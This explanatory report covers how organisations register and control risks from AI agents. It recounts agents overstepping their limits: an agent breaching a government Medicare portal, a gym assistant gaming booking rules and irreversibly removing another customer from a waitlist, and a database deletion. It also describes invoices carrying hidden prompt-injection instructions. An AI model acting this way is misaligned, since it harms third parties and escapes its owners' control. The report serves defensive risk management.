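OpenAI noticed the breach only while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It had started that review after its models reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in another incident that became known in July. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited to inform anyone because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have become known without the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

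The agent had more internet access than it needed. To answer a question about health spending, it had to read published figures, but it could also write its own requests and send them to live servers. Narrower credentials would have made no difference, because the agent didn't use any. An egress control, which limits where a system may send data, could have stopped it. A list of approved websites might have failed, because a sensible list for this task might well have included the statistics portal, and the attack went through the portal's public interface. A stricter control would have let the model read saved copies of web pages and blocked all contact with live sites. That would almost certainly have prevented the breach, but it would also have kept the agent from filling in forms, even to request a legitimate table of statistics.

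Services Australia could also have prevented the breach by finding and repairing the flaw. The official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, urges agencies to reduce their old technology and limit the number of systems that face the internet. This ordinary security advice protects against criminals as well as stray agents. But an organisation that sends an agent onto the internet cannot control how well other people maintain their servers.

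The case shows that an organisation deciding on an agent's access has to consider other people's systems as well as its own. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations it can reach. With open internet access, that includes a great many servers belonging to strangers, some of which have flaws the agent may be able to exploit. A security team could easily take the Five Eyes warning about sensitive data and critical systems to mean only its own, lock those down thoroughly, and still have an incident like this one.

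The breach also tested the agencies' advice about using existing processes. Services Australia correctly treated OpenAI's email as a vulnerability report, and its security team confirmed the flaw within a few days of reading it. Yet the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident only nine days after the email arrived. PM&C found that the government had designed and tested its incident processes well for malicious activity, but had not designed them to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they didn't consider the wider consequences early. An existing incident process can handle much of the technical work after an agent causes harm, but the organisation has to add instructions for recognising such a case and deciding who needs to know.

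### A gym booking

The smallest of the four incidents involved a personal AI assistant whose user wanted to reserve classes at an Australian gym. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant modified the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The story comes from an ABC News report of 10 August. The published summary does not explain how the assistant was able to change another customer's entry.

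The Australian Signals Directorate cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole the user did not intend. It reminded individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would not have stopped a careful user, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The harm came from what the assistant could do in the booking system. If the gym's server had let customers change only their own entries, the person on the waiting list would have been protected, whether the request came from an agent or a human. A separate check on dates would have enforced the booking period. The directorate also recommended that a person review and approve the agent's actions, which could have helped if the assistant had shown its user each change before making it.

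### How often does this happen?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents with too much access cause harm. The public learned of PocketOS because its founder wrote about it, of the AWS interruption because employees talked to a newspaper, and of the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually sent an email. A company that loses a database overnight and restores it by morning has little reason to tell anyone. Companies also don't announce that an agent with far too much access has finished its work without trouble. The four cases are good evidence of how harm can happen, but an organisation can't use them to estimate its likelihood for a risk register.

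OpenAI's review of its past runs is the closest thing to a systematic search for such incidents. It covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. In Australia alone, the agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. Dividing the incidents by the runs would give a tiny rate, but other organisations could not use it, because many of the runs may have had no internet access, the review was still under way, and the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. An invoice agent in an ordinary company also differs from these test agents in its tools, its instructions and how long it runs.

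Few organisations could afford to search as thoroughly. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised processors and its own models. Its competitor Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. That answer covers only one country's government, and Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have hacked the websites of other organisations.

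Better figures will probably have to come from mandatory reporting. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review, including one to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government was also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting regime. But if only AI developers have to report, the regime may miss cases like PocketOS, where a customer was running the agent and the developer might never have heard of the deletion.

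In the meantime, an organisation can collect some evidence of how often its own agents attempt something outside their permissions by logging every request its systems refuse. PocketOS would have had a warning if Railway had rejected the token.

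## How is an agent entered in an existing risk register?

An organisation enters an agent in its risk register much as it would a new payroll system. It lists the agent, assigns an owner, works out what the agent can reach and describes what could go wrong. It then rates that scenario, chooses a treatment and decides when to review it. NIST sets out the standard procedure in its IR 8286 series on bringing security risks into an organisation's general risk management. The main volume, by Quinn and colleagues, covers security risks of every kind, and an agent needs no special version of it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), likewise presents its advice on AI as an addition to existing frameworks.

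### Listing the agents and naming an owner

The organisation first lists its agents in an inventory. OpenAI recommends recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. The inventory should include pilots, which are easy to leave out because nobody depends on them yet. Even an agent working in a test environment can damage live systems, as PocketOS's agent did when it deleted the live database during routine work.

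The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Refusing access is the most useful of these measures. An inventory that relies on staff to fill in a form will miss some agents, but staff have a reason to register an agent if it can't log in to anything until they do.

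The rule does not work when an agent uses an employee's login, because the system then identifies only the employee. Some agents also create other agents to do parts of a task, and no list of names can be kept up to date with them. The organisation can instead register the parent agent and record how much of its access the agents it creates may inherit.

Each agent needs an owner with enough authority to switch it off. Quinn and colleagues separate responsibility from accountability: in a US federal agency, a system owner might be responsible for a system's risks while an authorising official is accountable for them. A developer or security team can look after an agent's controls day to day, but the accountable owner should be the person who runs the business process. That person would have to explain any loss and can weigh it against the agent's benefit. For an agent that pays suppliers,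 this is probably the finance director. UK government guidance on risk assessments also advises making clear who has the final say when advice conflicts.

### What can the agent reach?

OpenAI compares agents by their reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect, which is the most serious outcome an agent can cause before another independent decision is required.

OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If a person must approve every message before it goes out, the agent can't complete a harmful email by itself, so its maximum completed effect is smaller. But it has already read the records, and it may be able to disclose them through another path that needs no approval, such as a web request. The blast radius includes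 that leak and any harmful email that a tired employee approves without reading.

A limit reduces the blast radius only if something enforces it, as when a payment system rejects anything above a set amount. Nothing enforces an instruction like the one PocketOS's agent had against destructive commands.

The owner should fill in the reachable surface based on what the agent's credentials permit, which may be far more than its job description suggests, as PocketOS found. The list should also cover combinations of tools. Reading confidential files and sending email may each be fairly safe in separate agents, but an agent that can do both can send the files to a stranger. The list should also include destinations the agent can reach but has no credentials for, as the Medicare breach showed.

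This record is worth making before anyone estimates a probability. It consists mostly of facts an administrator can check, for instance by trying the credential on a test copy of the system.

### What does the provider answer for?

Agents often run partly on a provider's computers, so the provider operates some of the controls. OpenAI divides responsibility for security according to who manages the agent. If the organisation runs the agent on infrastructure it controls, the organisation manages the software, credentials and access controls, while the provider supplies the model and processes the data it receives. If the agent runs on the provider's platform, the provider takes over much of the service's security, including keeping customers' data separate, and must protect any credentials the platform stores.

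In both cases, the organisation still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may use, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action. The same is true in a mixed arrangement. If a remote agent calls a connector inside the organisation's network, the organisation remains responsible for the connector.

OpenAI sells agent platforms, so it has an interest in where this line falls. The line is still reasonable, because a provider can't know whether a particular customer's agent should be able to renew a contract. But it is too simple for many real systems. For example, Railway, whose token allowed the deletion at PocketOS, doesn't clearly fit under either "the enterprise" or "the model provider".

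The register entry should therefore name who operates each control it relies on. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it runs. If a provider can't show that a control works, the organisation would be wise to leave that control out when it estimates residual risk. A contract or an insurance policy can transfer some of the cost of a failure, but Quinn and colleagues point out that neither can transfer the loss of customers' trust.

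### A worked example: the payments agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay suppliers, and the agent may release up to $50,000 at a time without approval.

A register entry that says only "prompt injection" would be too vague to be useful, as would one that says only "floods". Quinn and colleagues want a scenario to name the source of the threat, the event, the weakness that allows it, the assets affected and the resulting harm. The company writes: "A criminal sends invoices containing hidden instructions. The agent, which can pay without approval, releases eight payments to the criminal's bank account before the accounts team notices. The company loses $400,000."

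Next comes the rating. The company guesses that this will happen 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years. Because an event can happen more than once in a year, a frequency is more convenient here than a probability:

expected annual loss = events per year × payments before detection × amount per payment

With the company's figures, this gives 0.3 × 8 × $50,000 = $120,000. The finance director then considers lowering the limit to $5,000 per payment. The last column of the table shows the result if the true frequency is ten times the company's guess.

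| Limit per payment | Loss from one event | Expected annual loss at 0.3 events a year | Expected annual loss at 3 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $5,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 |

If the company has underestimated the frequency tenfold, it loses $120,000 a year with the lower limit and $1.2 million a year without it. The $120,000 is what it had expected to lose with the higher limit. The lower limit therefore reduces the loss from a wrong estimate, even though the company knows no more about the true frequency than before.

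The lower limit has a cost, because a person must now approve payments above $5,000. If there are 2,000 of these a year and a clerk paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each, the checks cost $30,000 a year. The lower limit saves $360,000 each time the fraud happens, so on average it pays for itself if the fraud happens more than once in twelve years. The finance director only needs to believe that the fraud is more frequent than that, and can decide without knowing whether it happens 0.3 or 3 times a year.

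The most doubtful figure in the example is the number of payments, eight. If the accounts team finds the fraud by reading the bank statement each morning, the fraud can continue until the next morning, however many payments that allows. An agent could make 80 payments of $5,000 overnight and again lose $400,000, and a criminal who knew the limit would split the invoices to fit within it.

The company should therefore also cap the total that the agent can pay to new bank accounts before a person reviews them, say at $40,000. This lowers the maximum completed effect from $400,000 to $40,000, because the payment system would block anything above the cap. The $400,000 figure relied on an estimate of how quickly somebody would notice the fraud, and a slower accounts team might have lost far more.

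The figures also leave out secondary losses, and Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving them out can make a risk look smaller than it is. The company would have to pay investigators, for example, and genuine suppliers might charge late fees while the agent was frozen.

### Treatment, risk appetite and review

Lowering the limit mitigates the risk. The company could also avoid the risk by having the agent prepare payments and a person release them, or transfer part of it by buying fraud insurance. It could accept the risk if the loss were small enough.

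To decide, the finance director compares the residual risk with what the leaders have said they will tolerate. Suppose they will tolerate a loss of up to $50,000 from any single incident involving an agent, and expected losses of up to $25,000 a year from any one scenario. The original agent fails both tests, at $400,000 and $120,000. With the lower limit and the cap, it passes both, at $40,000 and $12,000. But if the true frequency is 3 a year, the agent still passes the first test and fails the second, so the company has to find out whether the frequency is that high.

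A second fraud within twelve months would be a good trigger for review. If frauds occur independently at a rate of 0.3 a year, two or more will fall in the same year only about 4% of the time, compared with about 80% at a rate of 3 a year. Two frauds in a year would therefore be strong evidence that the company had guessed too low a rate.

Learning only from actual frauds is expensive, so the company should also watch for earlier signs. Quinn and colleagues call these key risk indicators and give the example of outsiders scanning an organisation's network more often, which may precede an attack. For the payments agent, a useful indicator would be the number of payments the system refuses because they exceed the limit or the cap. A sudden rise might mean someone is trying to manipulate the agent, or that the limit no longer suits the business.

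OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. Some of these changes happen without anyone in the organisation deciding on them. For example, a supplier's update may let a connector write records that it could previously only read. A change of model should also trigger a review, because the organisation estimated the risk for the old model.

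The finished entry might look like this. It follows the NIST template, with added fields for residual risk and review.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A criminal's invoices carry hidden instructions; the payments agent releases eight false payments before detection |
| Category | Fraud (agent: supplier payments) |
| Likelihood | 0.3 events a year; low confidence |
| Impact | $400,000 per event, excluding secondary losses |
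| Exposure | $120,000 a year |
| Response | Mitigate: $5,000 limit per payment; $40,000 cap on new bank accounts before review |
| Response cost | $30,000 a year |
| Residual risk | $40,000 per event; $12,000 a year |
| Owner | Finance director |
| Status | Limit in force; cap due next month |
| Review | Yearly, and after a second event in 12 months, a rise in refused payments, or a change of tools, access or model |

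The status line matters because the residual figures assume the cap is in force. Until it is, the finance director has accepted a larger risk than the table suggests. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping assumptions and calculations in a separate risk detail record to keep the register short. The guess about eight payments belongs in that record, where a reviewer can challenge it.

### Does an agent need its own line?

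An agent is usually entered as a new cause of a risk already in the register, such as fraud, data breach or outage. If an agent could contribute to fraud, for example, the owner of the fraud risk should re-rate the existing entry to include it. Each agent needs its own entry in the organisation's inventory, but not in the risk register, because the register lists scenarios.

With this arrangement, people who understand the loss assess the agent. A fraud manager is more likely than an AI specialist to know how long the company takes to notice a false invoice. The arrangement also avoids counting the same $400,000 under both "fraud" and "AI". A single entry called "AI agents" would be the worst choice, because it would combine a meeting scheduler with a payments agent and leave no specific loss to analyse.

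A scenario should have a separate line if no existing line covers the loss. For example, the company may have a line for being hacked but none for an agent breaking into another organisation's server. An agent should also have its own line if its risk needs a different owner or treatment from the rest of the category, or if it exceeds the tolerance by itself. The payments agent met that last condition before the company lowered its limit.

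A separate entry is also useful when one fault could cause several losses together. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a register that lists a website outage and a help desk outage. It may need a third entry for both failing at once, when customers can neither use the site nor ask for help. If a company runs its payments, customer service and software updates on agents that use the same model, a bad update to the model could disrupt all three at once. If the register listed only three separate risks with different owners, each owner would see only part of the problem.

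The organisation should tag every line that involves an agent, so that its leaders can find those lines and add them up. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to leave very small risks out of the register if they apply the same threshold everywhere. The risk from an agent that books meeting rooms may fall below that threshold, but the agent should stay in the inventory because someone may later give it access to the whole company's calendars.

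### How far can anyone trust the ratings?

Critics can fairly object to this procedure's likelihood estimates, because reliable figures on agent incidents are lacking. The invented company's estimate of 0.3 could easily be 0.03 or 3. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe threat intelligence on agents as still evolving, and write that industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms rather than on threats unique to agents.

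An organisation can correct such a guess only slowly from its own experience. The probability that the payments agent runs for a year without an incident is 74% if the true frequency is 0.3 events a year, and still about 5% if it is 3. One clean year is mild evidence for the lower figure, but can't safely rule out the higher one. After three clean years the company could be fairly confident that the frequency is below 1 a year if the agent and its attackers had stayed the same, but both will have changed by then.

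Engineers with far better data have made large errors too. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas also argue that software and people don't fail at random as worn parts do, so a probability of failure may not describe them well. Language models behave partly at random, but a particular wording in an invoice may fool a model every time.

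Attackers create a further difficulty because they choose their targets. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to assessing terrorism with methods designed for engineered systems, since terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do. Similarly, a criminal may well look for a company whose agent pays invoices without approval, and may try again with better wording if the first invoice fails. The frequency entered in the register therefore depends partly on the controls and on who knows about them. The objection has less force for mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, where nobody was adapting to the controls.

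The estimates also depend on who makes them. Quinn and colleagues warn of availability bias, the tendency to overrate threats that come easily to mind. A finance director who has just read about PocketOS may worry about deleted databases and neglect false invoices. They also warn of overconfidence, which seems likely in a team rating an agent it has spent six months building.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of numbers. This is a grid that combines a word for likelihood with a word for impact to give a colour or rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour such grids when they have little or no data, which is the situation with agents. It credits the risk analyst Anthony Cox with showing that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

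In an invented example of a risk matrix, a likelihood below 0.2 events a year is low and one between 0.2 and 1 is medium. An impact below $50,000 is low and one between $50,000 and $500,000 is medium. Two medium scores make a medium risk, and a low score with a medium one makes a low risk.

| Risk | Events a year | Loss per event | Matrix rating | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends duplicate refunds | 0.25 | $60,000 | Medium | $15,000 |
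| Agent leaks a customer list | 0.19 | $450,000 | Low | $85,500 |

The matrix ranks the refunds above the leak, although the leak's expected cost is nearly six times as high. Such reversals become a serious problem when more frequent events tend to cost less. This plausibly describes agents, which may make many small mistakes and very occasionally delete a database.

A matrix can also hide an improvement. Suppose the finance director had lowered the payment limit to $7,000. Eight payments would then cost $56,000 instead of $400,000, but the impact would still be "medium" and the rating wouldn't change. A manager judged by the rating would therefore have no incentive to lower the limit.

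A better-designed risk matrix helps somewhat. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, presents a version whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. The UK used this version in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people using it correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks, when guessing which of two risks was worse would get about nine right.

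An organisation does better to write down ranges. The payments agent might cause between 0.03 and 3 events a year, so its expected annual loss is between $12,000 and $1.2 million with the old limit, and between $1,200 and $120,000 with the new one. These ranges are very wide because the likelihood is so uncertain, but they still show that the lower limit is worth having over most of the range. Quinn and colleagues prefer numerical methods where the data allow them. For agents, the data on impact are much better than the data on likelihood, since an administrator can look up a payment limit. The organisation should therefore use impact to decide which agents need attention first.

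### Failures between components

A register entry usually follows one chain of events from cause to loss. Some accidents don't have such a chain because no part of the system fails. Leveson and Thomas describe a car ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill when rental cars wouldn't start on arrival. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, which worked as their designers intended.

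Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that the Five Eyes agencies recommend, to find such problems before they happen. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over the whole system. The analysts don't need to know how often something happens, so the lack of figures for agents is no obstacle. *RL-STPA* (2026) summarises the method in five steps:

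1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and where the system's boundaries lie.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.
5. Turn the results into requirements that prevent it.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the invented payments agent, the most important command is "release payment", and the answers might be:

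| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The agent leaves the electricity bill unpaid | Alert a person when an invoice is overdue |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent pays a supplier whose bank details have just changed | Hold the payment until a person confirms the details |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the fraud check has finished | Reject any payment without a completed check |
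| It goes on too long or stops too soon | A batch continues after the finance team orders a stop | Cancel all queued payments on a stop order |

The fourth step is to look for causes, including interactions between components. In the case of the unfinished fraud check, suppose the checking service is slow at the end of the month, and the payment system treats ten seconds without a reply as "no objection" so that a fault in the service can't block the payroll. The agent has instructions to pay on time, so it submits everything on the last day. Each of these choices is sensible on its own, and separate reviews of the components would probably approve all three. Together, they cause the company to pay most of its invoices unchecked on the day when a false one is least likely to stand out.

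In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason in an email to the user's colleagues, even though all three tools work properly and there is no attacker.

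Doshi and colleagues start by asking who has a stake in the system and what they value. A leak of private information is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late message is a loss to the other people in the meeting, who value timely notice. The researchers therefore require that emails contain only essential details and that everyone affected hears promptly of a change. They then restate these requirements as rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule keeps the user's private details out of any email to someone else, and the other requires a message to every participant after each change.

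Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a mathematical model of the system. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them, it found none in the sequences of steps it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test checked only the design, as they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found everything that older methods found and more, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and the older methods include some very laborious ones from aerospace. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive. Both may be right, because a method that saves an aircraft maker months could still be a lot of work for a company used to filling in one line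 of a spreadsheet. Such a company also has few examples to copy. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems.

Language models can do some of the work, but they bring risks of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted tool for safety analysis and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An organisation that uses such a tool should add it to the inventory.

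The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends assessing risk both component by component and across the whole system. For most agents, an ordinary register entry and a firm limit on access are enough. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is worth the effort for an agent that could do more damage than the organisation is willing to tolerate, or for several agents that depend on one another's outputs. Each unsafe command found this way can go into the register as a scenario, with an owner and a treatment like any other. After an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory, to investigate why controls across the whole system failed to prevent it.

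## Which existing security controls carry over to agents, and which must change?

Once a risk is in the register, the organisation has to treat it, usually with security controls it already runs for its staff and other software. Mapping means finding the existing control that should address each of an agent's risks and deciding whether the control still works when the user is an agent. Some controls need no change, others need new settings or an extra step, and occasionally the organisation has no suitable control.

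The standard American catalogue of controls is SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It covers human errors and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks, and leaves many details for each organisation to decide. For instance, the account management control requires regular reviews of accounts but doesn't say how often. A company could review staff accounts once a year and agents' accounts once a month. NIST calls a version of the catalogue adapted to one technology an overlay. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, whoever writes an overlay can select controls, modify them for particular risks, add guidance and set the details that the catalogue leaves open.

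A control carries over most easily if it works the same way no matter who or what is acting. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives the example of encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Separate backups and divided networks also protect a company regardless of how an agent chooses its actions.

Controls that depend on expectations about the user are more likely to need changing. One example is separation of duties, the rule that the employee who enters an invoice may not also release the payment. Suppose two employees each miss one false invoice in ten, independently of each other. Both will miss about one in a hundred, so if criminals send 200 false invoices a year, about two get through. The company then replaces both employees with agents that have separate accounts but run on the same model. If each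 agent also misses one false invoice in ten, and hidden text that fools one always fools the other, about 20 get through. An auditor who checks only the accounts would still find the control in place.

The table below maps eight risks this way, with control names and codes from SP 800-53. Most of the changes come from NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a session on 5 May. The essay lists what agents may need under each function of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

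| Agent risk | Existing control | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account outlives its project, or several agents share a key | Account management (AC-2) | Give each agent its own identity, an owner and credentials that expire quickly |
| An agent uses a valid permission for something outside its task | Access enforcement (AC-3) | Tie limits to the task as well as the identity; require approval for sensitive actions |
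| One agent checks another that runs on the same model | Separation of duties (AC-5) | Have a person, or software with fixed rules, make one of the two decisions |
| Investigators can't tell why an agent acted, or for whom | Content of audit records (AU-3) | Record what the agent read, which tools it called and who approved the action |
| An agent behaves differently although nobody changed its code | Configuration change control (CM-3) | Treat the model, instructions, tools and memory as part of the configuration |
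| A supplier's model or connector is compromised | Supplier assessments and reviews (SR-6) | List every model and connector, fix the versions and review them again after updates |
| An agent misuses access it legitimately has | Insider threat programme (PM-12) | Rely on firm limits and a way to stop the agent, since vetting and deterrence don't work |
| An authorised agent causes harm and nobody treats it as an incident | Incident handling (IR-4) | Widen the definition, prepare for unintended actions, and test the agent before restarting it |

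Account management must change for agents. Organisations usually close a person's account when the personnel department reports that the person has left. That report never comes for an agent, so its credential should expire unless the owner renews it.

Investigators need logs to include the text an agent retrieved, because a hidden instruction may appear nowhere else. But if the agent read confidential emails, the log now contains them too, which makes it a target for thieves. NIST recommends redacting secrets from logs and protecting audit records against tampering. The organisation also has to restrict which people and other agents can read the logs.

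Change management normally starts with a change request, but an agent's behaviour can also change without one, when the provider updates the model or the agent stores something misleading in its memory. A company can ask the provider to keep the agent on a fixed model version, but only until the provider withdraws that version.

On supplier security, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a 12 May session considers an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. It might record the model version, training data sources, standing instructions and any outside services. Some commenters considered such lists necessary for audits, while others found the standards and tools too immature. A list would help a company find every agent that uses a compromised connector, but would be much less useful for predicting how a new model will behave.

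### What the frameworks offer

Two NIST projects should eventually give organisations a ready-made mapping of existing controls to agents, but neither had produced final guidance on agents by late 2026. One is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its December 2025 draft, by Megas and colleagues, assumes that an organisation already has a security programme.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters wanted a separate section on agents, but NIST preferred to add material to the parts of the framework where agents make the most difference, arguing that organisations would find a separate section harder to apply. Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where it identifies nothing specific to AI, because they thought it might hide places where AI does change the risk. NIST proposed replacing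 it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". The new wording is clumsier but more accurate, since there may be differences that nobody has found.

As of mid-November 2026, the page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments", and the latest draft it showed was from December 2025. The name changed from "Cyber AI Profile" after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

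The second project adapts SP 800-53 itself and should be more specific. NIST renamed it from COSAiS to COSIS in October. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. Only the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, has even an outline to download. In May, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) scheduled the series for 2026 to early 2027, with agents in the last of four volumes. A company that deploys agents now will have to map the SP 800-53 controls to them itself.

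A company can take a list of risks from the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first entry, "agent goal hijack", as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. Other entries include the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of inherited credentials. FINOS, an open-source organisation for the financial industry, refers to the list in its AI governance framework. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents, which a company might overlook if it started from its existing controls.

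MITRE ATLAS is more useful to people who test defences. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, uses it to catalogue techniques for attacking AI systems and measures against them. Because ATLAS focuses on attacks, it is little help in a case like PocketOS, where the agent itself made the mistake. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a vulnerability database for AI and an extension of ATLAS.

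ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, and some customers may ask for the certificate. The certificate applies to the management system, so a certified company could still have an agent whose access token allows it to delete the company's database.

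### Do agents bring new problems or inherit old ones?

After an agent interrupted Amazon's Cost Explorer, Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. Many security professionals likewise see agents as one more kind of account with too many rights. In its May slides, NIST also expected the controls for AI systems to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software".

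The PocketOS case supports this view. SP 800-53 already had controls for least privilege and for storing backups separately, and both were relevant there without any AI-specific wording.

The opposing argument is that agents break the assumptions behind several controls. Code review before release depends on the reviewed program being the one that will run, but an agent in effect writes new programs as it works. Input validation depends on a developer being able to specify valid input, which is easy for a date and nearly impossible for a supplier's letter. Patching depends on someone being able to repair the flaw, but Megas and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and are difficult to mitigate even once found.

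NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security in early 2026 and received more than 500 responses. According to the official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5), commenters widely agreed that agents present novel threats and that concerns about these threats hold back adoption. They also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adaptation.

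Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, separately reviewed the filings and counted more than 80 substantive ones. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. But commenters also treated agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and long series of actions at machine speed.

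The two positions are compatible, because each of those features is familiar by itself. Employees have delegated authority and can be unpredictable, but they work slowly enough for a colleague to notice. A script acts at machine speed, but only does what someone wrote. Existing controls tend to rely on the user being either slow or predictable. An agent can be both fast and unpredictable, so a company may need to combine an approval step designed for employees with a rate limit designed for software.

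The filings are better evidence of what industry wants NIST to write than of which controls fail. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition, which makes coding agents, recommends isolating agents in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Both recommendations may be sound, but Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that the company whose identity design becomes the standard would gain a lasting advantage over its competitors.

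Commenters with different products (Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body) all argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Other filings cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. A company should therefore never list "the model will refuse" as a control in its mapping.

Inherited problems explain most of the damage at PocketOS and AWS, but less of what happened with OpenAI's invoice agent, which stayed within its payment rights. Cleaning up permissions is therefore the right place to start, but it won't catch cases where an agent uses a reasonable permission in an unreasonable way.

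American bank examiners already work from a mixture of the two views. The framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published for them (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of AI and agents mostly under headings familiar to banks, such as vendor risk, operational resilience and internal audit, but adds a component on how closely people must supervise the system.

### Models as insiders

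In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies extend their existing practice to AI models by treating them as insider risks (Nadella, 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). The term normally refers to employees and contractors who could misuse their access. He argued that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious.

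Nadella argues that engineers can trace a conventional program's behaviour to a particular path in its code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. The company using the model therefore remains responsible, whatever assurances the provider gives. A second model can help check the first, but the company may then have one opaque system monitoring another. Nadella concludes that controls on access and actions must be outside the model.

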